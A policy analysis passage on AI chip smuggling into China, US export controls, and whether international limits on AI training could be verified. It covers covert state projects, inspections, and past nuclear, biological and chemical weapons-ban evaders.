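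Epoch's final estimate combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion. The combined range is narrower than either original range, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. Both methods use some of the same cases, so the real uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

Two earlier estimates are lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. That would be about 10% of the training computing power China acquired that year, though CNAS thought anything from 1% to 40% was possible. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate through 2025. The table gives the medians in H100 equivalents (H100e), following Epoch AI's comparison.

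| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates are closer in number of chips (378,000 and 466,000) than in H100e, because Epoch thinks more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which are much faster than H100s. The three estimates roughly agree, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch modelled its resale method on CNAS's work, so an error in CNAS's work could have carried through to all three.

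C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, counted only what it could find in documents. In Chinese government records covering about six months, it found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Together, these are worth less than 1% as much as the servers in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The findings can't confirm or refute Epoch's total, and are more useful as evidence of who the buyers are.

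### Who the smugglers were

The people in Epoch AI's twelve cases range from a college student with six chips to a co-founder of a large American manufacturer. Most of the cases rest on allegations that no court has tested. In all the diversion cases that Epoch knows of, the chips went through middlemen. They had a strong incentive to take part because buyers in China pay perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. One order of servers worth about $50 million reportedly sold for $103 million.

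Supermicro, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside contractor with conspiring to send its servers to China without a licence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Prosecutors haven't said how much of the rest reached China, and Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in servers arrived there.

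The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men. Sun's plea establishes his own guilt and makes it very likely that a scheme existed, but a court has yet to decide who else was responsible.

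Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that rents computing power to Chinese customers. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's data centres. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but Epoch considers it possible that none did. Singapore has investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations, and Malaysia is investigating whether companies re-exported chips from its territory. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

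On 8 December 2026, prosecutors connected the two cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) adds a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the Supermicro case and alleges that the scheme also served Megaspeed and its customers, though Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants. If any of the chips missing from Megaspeed came from the Supermicro scheme, Epoch's estimate counts them twice, because it treats the two cases as separate and adds them together.

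### Private smugglers and a state's gain

These middlemen appear to be non-state actors who smuggled for profit, but their customers are harder to classify. Viviani (2026) reports in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* that Shao owns a company that makes parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegations that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. American officials suspect a former Megaspeed executive of spying for China. C4ADS found that most of the institutions behind the 56 documented chips had links to the Chinese government and defence industry.

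None of this shows that Beijing organised the smuggling. It may not have needed to, because high prices and a legal market at home were enough to attract private suppliers, and the government can deny responsibility for what they do abroad. China's treatment of the H20 suggests that it can control chip imports when it wants to, so it probably tolerates the grey market by choice.

This also makes it harder to rate states and non-state actors separately, because a criminal group that could never train a frontier model can still supply chips to a government that could. The break-even example treated states' and non-state actors' chances of success as independent. But because states can hire smugglers, stopping non-state actors would also lower the states' chance.

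### Renting chips instead of smuggling them

When Epoch AI published its estimate of chip smuggling in April 2026, American rules generally permitted Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, subject to checks on the customer and the use. Epoch therefore excluded rented chips, and adding them to the total would count a generally legal trade as smuggling.

Rental is also less dangerous than smuggling from Washington's point of view. The United States can press the operator of a foreign data centre to cut off a customer, but it has no such control over smuggled chips. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have argued in an article for CNAS that the United States should rent chips to China rather than sell them. However, a customer who loses access to rented chips still keeps any model it has already trained on them.

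On 16 November 2026, BIS restricted this route by requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and certain other countries to identify their end users, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Wang (2026) reported in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that the Commerce Secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards.

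Megaspeed illustrates why rental and smuggling are difficult to police separately. A company that rents out computing power has a legitimate reason to import tens of thousands of chips. Import records alone don't show whether it still has them, so checking requires a physical count.

### How the cases came to light

Sellers caught some smuggling attempts early. Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off federal investigators about three people who allegedly tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million, according to The Daily Signal, and by February 2024 the purchases appeared to have fallen through. Estimates of smuggling leave out foiled attempts like this one because no chips reached China.

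The larger schemes lasted much longer. The one at Supermicro began around October 2023, and prosecutors brought charges almost two and a half years later. They allege that the defendants deceived the company's own auditors in August 2025 and tried to deceive government inspectors afterwards. Inspections are therefore not much use unless the inspectors can confirm that the chips they see are the real ones.

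Nvidia's inspectors became suspicious of Megaspeed. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let the inspectors look at some of its boxes (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Commerce Department had asked for Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed a month earlier, but Nvidia says it never received a formal warning (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. Nvidia had previously said it had no evidence of this.

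Politics may have caused some of the delay. In November, Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid damaging relations with China, the Associated Press reported. If so, the government put off acting on its suspicions to protect its relationship with the country that benefited. Governments would face the same temptation under a treaty, and it would probably be stronger if accusing a great power of cheating could end the agreement.

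BIS was also short of money. It had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls, while CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. CNAS recommended a larger budget and rewards for whistleblowers. In May 2026, the Senate unanimously passed a bill to create such rewards, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). Epoch AI's assumed detection rate of 25% thus applies to a poorly funded agency without a system for tracking chips, and a serious effort might do considerably better.

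### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring better chip tracking. A U.S. House draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) would require the Commerce Secretary to set standards for security mechanisms on chips. One candidate is software of the kind CNAS recommends, which would let an owner prove that a chip is not in China. Nvidia has already developed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help locate its chips.

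The chip security bill cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By 9 December it was part of the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The same package includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Nvidia had successfully lobbied against a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, in 2025.

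Location checks would address the weakness that the Megaspeed case exposed, because the seller would no longer depend on a customer's willingness to open its boxes. They would presumably do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China. A ban on Blackwell sales could make smuggling more profitable. During the months when the H20 needed a licence, smugglers moved chips worth over $1 billion into China, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites.

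### Did the controls work?

The argument that the controls slowed China rests mainly on quantity. China had about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, including 660,000 that were smuggled but not counting rented chips. That was under a tenth of the world's total and only slightly more than OpenAI was using. Smuggled chips also cost more, and Chinese alternatives were not ready. Of the 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 whose training hardware was public, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to CNAS.

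CNAS nevertheless concluded that smuggling had probably undermined the controls significantly. The best evidence that the controls failed is that leading Chinese models trail American ones by only about four months. But Chinese companies have also kept up by finding better algorithms and learning from the outputs of American models, which chip controls don't prevent. The size of the gap therefore doesn't show whether Chinese models would have trailed by less, or not at all, if China could have bought as many chips as it liked.

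The other criticism is that the controls pushed China to build its own chips. China's restrictions on the H20 support this, since they show that the government is willing to give up legal foreign chips. DeepSeek's plan to run its models on Huawei chips supports it too. But China set up its national chipmaking fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, and would have wanted its own industry anyway. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is about 4% of Nvidia's. So far the controls have deprived China of many more chips than its own factories have been able to replace, though that could change over a decade.

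The share of the controls' effect that smuggling undid depends on how many chips China would have had without the controls, which nobody knows. Epoch AI's percentages imply that the world had about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. If China would have held 20% of them without controls, perfect enforcement would have denied it about 3.2 million, and smuggling undid about a fifth of that. If China would have held only 10%, perfect enforcement would have denied it 1 million, and smuggling undid two thirds of that. The 20% figure seems more realistic for the world's second-largest economy, which suggests that the controls substantially slowed the growth of China's computing power.

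Export controls can survive a large leak, because every chip kept out reduces China's computing power a little. Smuggling could undermine a limit on training far more easily. Epoch AI estimates that the servers in the Supermicro case had the computing power of about 141,000 H100s, nearly enough to match Grok 4's training in 100 days. If all of them had reached a single buyer, that buyer could have passed the Scher draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about five hours. The buyer would have needed a site with more than 100 megawatts of power, but nobody has had to hide such a site in China, where trading these chips is legal.

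## Whether a state could hide a large AI project

If China signed a treaty that limited AI training and then cheated, it would have to hide its training site from foreign inspectors, satellites and spies, perhaps for years. Any secret project would need chips that inspectors hadn't counted, buildings and electricity for them, staff who kept quiet, and research good enough to make progress with far less hardware than the world's legal projects have. Other governments could look for traces of all of these.

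Most published assessments assume that a cheater would be very capable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats a well-funded, skilled state as the main threat and examines how the United States and China could check on each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025), an Oxford report, deliberately makes four pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train a large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. A scheme that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions.

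Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, worked on both assessments and on a later paper about research limits. The assessments' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

### Cheating in known data centres

A violator could try to misuse chips in data centres that inspectors already visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared models came from the process their developers reported, that those models have the properties the rules require, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has secret data centres or large scattered collections of chips. A violator would exploit the weakest check, so doing the other three well helps only to a limited extent.

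Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, drawing partly on interviews with 18 experts.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
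| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much computing took place, and inspectors check that the declared work accounts for it | Unsolved technical problems and a need for trusted computers to do the checking |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people can lie |
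| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Third parties can't easily confirm the findings |

They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, but they expect a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The other three layers could provide some assurance with little preparation.

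Harack and colleagues similarly judged that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025 but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Devices outside the chip might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. New features inside the chip would take several years to spread through the world's stock of chips, and a rival might never believe that the features had no hidden purpose.

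Taps and sensors work only on chips that inspectors have found. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) concludes that secret data centres are the hardest challenge. The value of a strict treaty depends heavily on how well governments could find them.

### Chips missing from the count

Chips are the natural place to start looking for a hidden AI project. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that large computing clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and that governments can measure them and restrict who gets them.

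Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory, as the draft treaty does, and relying less on searches for secret buildings. One reason is that fewer than 20 factories matter for AI chip production. Governments would declare their existing chips, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to confirm that they were not moved. New chips could also report their approximate location, but only if the reporting system resisted tampering.

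With roughly 20 million H100e in the world in mid-2026, even a count that was off by only 1% would be off by 200,000 H100e, about two and a half times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site. The hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips that Epoch AI believes are in China make the problem worse. Comparing factory output with declared stocks might show that chips were missing, but not where they were or whether they still worked.

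A government that expected to sign a treaty could also start setting chips aside during negotiations. Slow negotiations would therefore give a cheating government more time to prepare, unless tracking began first. Scher and Thiergart urge governments to start tracking chips now, including resales, whether or not an agreement is close.

### A site and its electricity

A scenario discussed below involves a secret project with 500,000 H100e. At 1.45 kilowatts per H100, a project of that size would draw 725 megawatts before cooling. It would need about 430 megawatts with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, and about 1,050 with Huawei chips like those at Horinger. San Diego uses an average of 800 megawatts, which is within that range.

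A single site of this size would be one of the largest data centres in the world, and satellites would probably detect its construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines what such images can show at two large sites, Khazna's in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus. It notes that nobody had published a baseline assessment of the method's benefits and limits. Analysts already knew where both sites were, so success there is weak evidence that the method would find a site that a government had tried to conceal.

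Spreading the chips out would make them much harder to find. According to Scher and Thiergart, a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use. They think this is too little to reveal the site, and that a state could probably hide a cluster of that size if it had the chips. When they wrote in 2024, the world had around 500 data centres with capacities above 10 megawatts, and AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centres' electricity use. Checking every building with a suitable power supply would mean inspecting hundreds of places with no AI chips.

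The secret project would need a hundred sites of this size working together. Public training runs over the ordinary internet are still about a thousandth the size of Grok 4's training run. But Google has trained Gemini models across several data centres over its own fast network, and a state could build fast connections too. Scher and Thiergart expect training across many sites to become practical enough for a state. They say a government determined to break a treaty could afford it even if it cost 30% more than training at one site.

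Electricity use will also become a weaker clue over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. If that continued, the newest chips at the start of 2029 could provide 500,000 H100e while using about 170 megawatts. A project running on chips diverted years earlier wouldn't benefit from these efficiency gains.

A government that scatters an AI project across many sites can reduce its exposure to satellites. But a hundred sites need more builders, technicians and guards than one, so more people will know that something is going on.

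### The people who would know

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For someone in a secret state project, asylum for their whole family might matter more than money.

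A secret project is more likely to be exposed if more people know about it. Suppose each insider has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of exposing the project, independently of the others. With 100 insiders, the chance that at least one exposes it in a year is about 10%. With 1,000, it is 63%. The real chance per person could be much lower, because the government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. But the government would also have to keep the secret from families, suppliers and local officials who notice signs of the project.

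The small number of experts also helps investigators, because intelligence agencies could keep track of many of them. Investigators could interview researchers about what they have worked on since the treaty began, and look for unusual hiring. Lie detectors would add little for now, because scientists haven't established that polygraph tests are reliable for screening, even though the CIA and NSA require their staff to take them.

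Harack and colleagues are less enthusiastic about relying on people. They consider these methods quick to set up and useful alongside others, but too unreliable to support an agreement alone. They differ from Scher mostly because they have a different problem in mind. A machine can provide better evidence than an interview in a known data centre, but a secret site has no such machine, and a frightened engineer may be the only source.

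Spies might also become more important as AI improves. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will fill the information environment with disinformation and noise and may make electronic communications less secure, making human sources more valuable. But it suggests that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will operate, which would make it harder to recruit and meet those sources.

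AI could also reduce the number of people who know the secret. Scher points out that a covert project currently needs both experts and chips, but will need only chips once AI systems can do the research themselves. With 50 insiders instead of 1,000, the yearly chance of exposure in the calculation above falls from 63% to about 5%. Since AI already does a growing share of the work at the leading companies, a treaty that relied mainly on whistleblowers could become less effective within a few years.

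### Research that needs few chips

A covert project also has to find better algorithms, and much of this work is easy to hide. According to a study Scher cites, developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s cost about $200,000 and draw about 12 kilowatts. Scher calls a cluster of that size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

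The other half of the innovations took more computing, and even those that took less still need testing at scale, since many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model. Someone with a secret laboratory but no large secret data centre would therefore want to use a legal one for the bigger runs. This is why Scher considers it especially valuable to check monitored training runs for unfamiliar methods. Such checks would be useless against a state with enough hidden chips to do the large runs as well.

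Scher lists 28 possible measures for enforcing research limits, many of which apply to organisations that inspectors already know about. AI systems could review a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect its other secrets. Inspectors could work permanently at the company, as they have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Authorities could also test new models for improvements that the declared computing and methods don't explain, but this requires access that a covert project would never give.

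Making frontier AI research illegal could matter more than any inspection. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the world's effort on this research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Criminal penalties wouldn't deter researchers whose own government had ordered the work, but a covert project would have far fewer outside discoveries to copy and would have to make more of them itself.

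### Staying hidden for years

Each year gives the other side another chance to find the project. If the chance of discovery is 30% a year and each year is independent, the chance of staying hidden for five years is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The table compares this with the results for a lower and a higher annual chance of discovery.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Still hidden after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
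|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

The 30% yearly chance of detection is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true rate. At 30%, a project that took a year or two would have roughly even odds or better of finishing undetected, while one that took ten years would almost certainly be found. A project's computing power and the quality of its algorithms therefore affect its chances of staying secret as well as how much it can achieve.

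The assumption that each year is independent overstates the inspectors' chances, because some projects will be much better hidden than others. Suppose half have a 55% chance of discovery each year and half only 5%. The average in the first year is still 30%, but about 40% of all projects survive for five years and 30% survive for ten. Inspectors find most of the poorly hidden projects early, then find few of the rest each year.

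This also limits how much finding nothing can reassure a government. Suppose it initially sees a 20% chance that its rival has a secret project. After five years of searching without finding one, it should lower that estimate to 4% if the yearly detection rate is 30% for all projects, or to 9% if half the projects are well hidden. Either figure would be low enough for a state to keep complying in the earlier stag hunt examples, which needed at most 62% confidence that the rival was complying, but searching could never make a government certain.

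### The secret project in AI 2040

The most detailed public estimate of a covert project comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that presents a proposal called Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the nonprofit wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the chip supply, move nearly all existing chips to data centres that both could audit, and gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. AI would keep improving much faster than under the Scher draft.

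Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, reports the scenario team's estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The team calculates that if China hid the other 1.5% and trained the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The covert-project supplement estimates that China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and both countries were competent. A hidden share of 1.5% is therefore close to the pessimistic end. The scenario has about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. In the branch where China attempts a covert project, the project has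 about 500,000.

The team expects the secret project to progress slowly, mainly because the legal projects would have far more computing power. About half of the 200 million H100e would go to AI research and development, 200 times as much as the secret project would have. Plan A also limits algorithmic progress and improves AI mainly by adding chips, because algorithms can leak to a covert project more easily than chips can. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, bases the case for verification on the claim that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars. A passage that a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog puts the covert project's chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough at less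 than 10%.

Plan A's optimistic estimate depends on the legal projects continuing to advance, so it doesn't apply to a treaty that halts progress altogether. On the assumptions used earlier, a hidden project with 500,000 H100e could do about 1.75 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, three and a half times Grok 4's training compute. That is small next to Plan A's legal projects, but the hidden project would pass the Scher draft's ceiling in under an hour and a half. If everyone else had stopped, it would be the most powerful AI project in the world.

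One of the scenario's authors made a similar point in a forum debate hosted by the AI Futures Project, after a reader proposed dismantling the chip industry. The author said that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A but might matter much more under a long halt, because over ten years it could improve its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold and come within a few years of automating AI research. The reader thought this unlikely, believing that most chips break after about five years of use and that the project couldn't replace them. The reader also put the chance that spies would discover the project at more than 70%, and argued that even if it succeeded, there would be few robots or data centres for its AI to take over, whereas under Plan A there would be a great many.

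A halt seems to have two opposing effects on a covert project. It leaves the project with fewer chips and nowhere to get replacements, but it also makes each hidden chip more valuable because there are no legal projects to outpace the covert one. Which effect is larger depends on how far someone can get by improving algorithms alone, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

Other critics also focused on algorithms. One asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering methods that the rest of the world had agreed not to use. Another worried that a method could be so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware. If both governments knew about it, each could use it without the other noticing. Astral Codex Ten concedes that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, a deal between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible. The plan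 therefore aims to use the time it gains within a decade or two.

The reader who quoted the 10% figure objected that China might cheat even with poor odds, because if the deal slowed the United States, China would benefit from signing it whether or not its secret project succeeded. This is a fair criticism of the scenario's claim that cheating at such odds would not be worth the trouble. A low chance of success deters a government only if it would lose something by getting caught, which depends on how other countries respond.

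Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing. They remain substantially uncertain and have asked for further research. They are more confident about the late 2030s, when they expect much better lie detectors and monitoring that protects privacy. Even if those technologies arrive, an agreement would have to work without them in its first years.

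### What inspectors would learn

Stricter inspections would raise the chance of discovery, but governments may refuse them. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because two states can't make a deal if one needs more information to feel confident than the other can safely reveal, even if a deal would benefit both.

AI projects involve a lot of information worth stealing. Inspectors who read training code to check a limit could learn the developer's best algorithms. If they visit a military data centre, they learn where it is and perhaps what it does, which would help an attacker. Harack and colleagues call this trade-off between verification and secrecy the central political challenge for some of the agreements they consider.

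They think technology could greatly reduce the problem in known data centres. As a developer trained a model, its equipment would produce short codes that identified the data and software it was using. These would commit the developer to a record without revealing it. Later, the developer would send the record to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the record matched the codes, check whether the work was legal, and report only the result. Some existing chips have features that could support such a system, though nobody has shown that it could withstand attacks by the most capable states.

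No comparable technology can search for an undeclared site. If an intelligence agency suspects there are chips in a tunnel under a missile base, an inspector has to go in, and the host country will worry about what the inspector could learn about its missiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections of any facility in another member's territory, and the inspected country has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this power. Harack and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, which would make it easier to agree to inspections later.

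Following chips from the factory is less intrusive than searching buildings, which is another reason for Scher and Thiergart to prefer it. Inspectors need access to fewer sites, but they still need access to some. When a country turns an inspector away, its rivals have to decide whether it is protecting a legitimate secret or hiding a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat the refusal itself as a violation. That would make evasion harder but would also give governments with other secrets a reason not to sign.

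### Are open societies easier to check?

People looking for data centres in the United States have many sources of information. Epoch AI's researchers map them from satellite images, building permits and local legal documents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Journalists and residents also pay attention to large building projects, and an American who wants to expose a secret programme can go to the press or Congress.

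China publishes less than the United States, and its whistleblowers have fewer outlets and face greater risks. China would therefore probably find a secret American project more easily than the United States would find a Chinese one. China's advantage is smaller for very large sites. Epoch AI, for example, could estimate the Horinger site's computing power, electricity capacity and cost from outside.

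Secrecy also makes it harder for a closed state to prove that it is complying. Showing inspectors a data centre doesn't prove that the government has no others. An open country's press and public records provide some reassurance without diplomatic concessions. A closed country lacks these sources, so it has to admit more inspectors, who would learn more because the country had kept more hidden. The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore worst for the countries whose compliance others most need to check.

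The United States would be hard to check for a different reason: it has so many chips. Its five largest owners of AI computing power had about 15 million H100e at the end of 2025. If Chinese inspectors missed 1% of this, they would overlook more than 150,000 H100e. China had about 1.9 million in total, so missing 1% there would mean overlooking only 19,000. American openness would give outsiders more clues, but a project run by the military wouldn't appear in local building permits.

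### Smaller projects

A private group can avoid satellite detection much more easily than a state. A thousand H100s need about 1.5 megawatts and sixteen need about 23 kilowatts, so neither would stand out from ordinary commercial use. Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale computing from their scheme, partly because monitoring it would intrude on many more people and even extend to consumer hardware.

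The group would gain much less from secrecy. With a thousand H100s, it would need about eight years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which the state project above could finish in six days. If the group had a 5% chance of discovery each year, it would have a 66% chance of staying hidden that long. The state would face much closer scrutiny, but even with a 30% yearly chance of discovery, it would probably complete a far larger run before anyone noticed.

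Private groups also lack a government's protection from the police, and Scher expects some of them to reveal themselves by publishing results or organising events because they believe in what they are doing. He says established companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek have far more expertise than these isolated researchers, but authorities already know about the companies and can inspect them. He expects the isolated researchers to make slow progress, if any, unless they discover a fundamentally new approach.

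The main reason to worry about small groups is that one might discover a better way to train AI models in an eight-chip laboratory, which nobody can reliably find. The group would still need more chips to turn most such ideas into a frontier model, and trying to get them would expose it to suppliers and inspectors. A state that learned of the same idea and already had a hidden data centre could start applying the idea at once.

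## Who broke the bans on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Past weapons bans are the best evidence about who would break a ceiling on AI training. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, ban those weapons for every member. The table lists the main known evaders.

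| Evader | Programme | How it came to light | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Nuclear, 1981 to 1991, as an NPT member | Inspections after a lost war, helped by a defector | A few grams of weapons-usable material, no bomb |
| Libya | Nuclear, early 1980s to 2003, as an NPT member | Its own disclosure, after secret talks with Britain and the United States | No uranium enrichment, no bomb |
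| North Korea | Nuclear, first in secret as an NPT member, then openly after leaving in 2003 | Inspections in 1992 and American intelligence | A first test in 2006, then an arsenal |
| Syria | Nuclear reactor, early 2000s to 2007, as an NPT member | Foreign intelligence, then an Israeli air strike | A nearly complete reactor, lost in the strike |
| A. Q. Khan's network | Sales of nuclear technology to states, 1980s to 2004 | Intelligence work, a ship seizure and Libya's disclosure | Technology for Iran, Libya and North Korea |
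| Soviet Union | Biological, 1973 to 1991, as a member of the convention | Defectors in 1989 and 1992 | Huge stocks of anthrax, smallpox and other agents |
| Syria | Chemical, after joining the convention in 2013 | Its attacks, and the investigations that followed | Repeated use in its civil war |
| Aum Shinrikyo | Chemical and biological, about 1990 to 1995 | Its attacks | About 20 deaths from sarin, none known from biological agents |

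Six of the eight are states. Of the two non-state actors, Khan's network sold to states, and only Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, wanted the weapons for itself.

### Four states that hid nuclear work

A bomb needs plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched uranium, which has an unusually large share of the isotope that can explode. Getting this material is the hardest step, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrate on tracking it. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the original inspection system covered only sites that governments had declared, and that negotiators assumed intelligence agencies would find any others.

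Iraqi scientists developed a secret enrichment method at Tuwaitha while IAEA inspectors were visiting two reactors at the same site. The method, which uses magnets to separate isotopes, dated from the Manhattan Project, and foreign experts had considered it too unpromising for anyone to pursue. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5 billion to $10 billion, according to *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* by Davis and Kay (1992), who both served on the inspection teams after the Gulf War.

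Iraq was installing the equipment in a large plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. During the war, foreign analysts thought the plant might make centrifuges or missiles. They worked out its real purpose only after inspectors had visited and a defector had described the project. Its substation could supply 175 megawatts, enough to run about 120,000 H100 chips, not counting the power needed for cooling. A government can therefore hide the purpose of a very large site, or at least could in the 1980s.

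Davis and Kay estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The IAEA agreed in a 2003 report to the Security Council that Iraq had been at or near the threshold of success in enrichment. But it found no sign that Iraq had made more than a few grams of usable material, and thought Iraqi scientists still faced significant hurdles in building the bomb itself.

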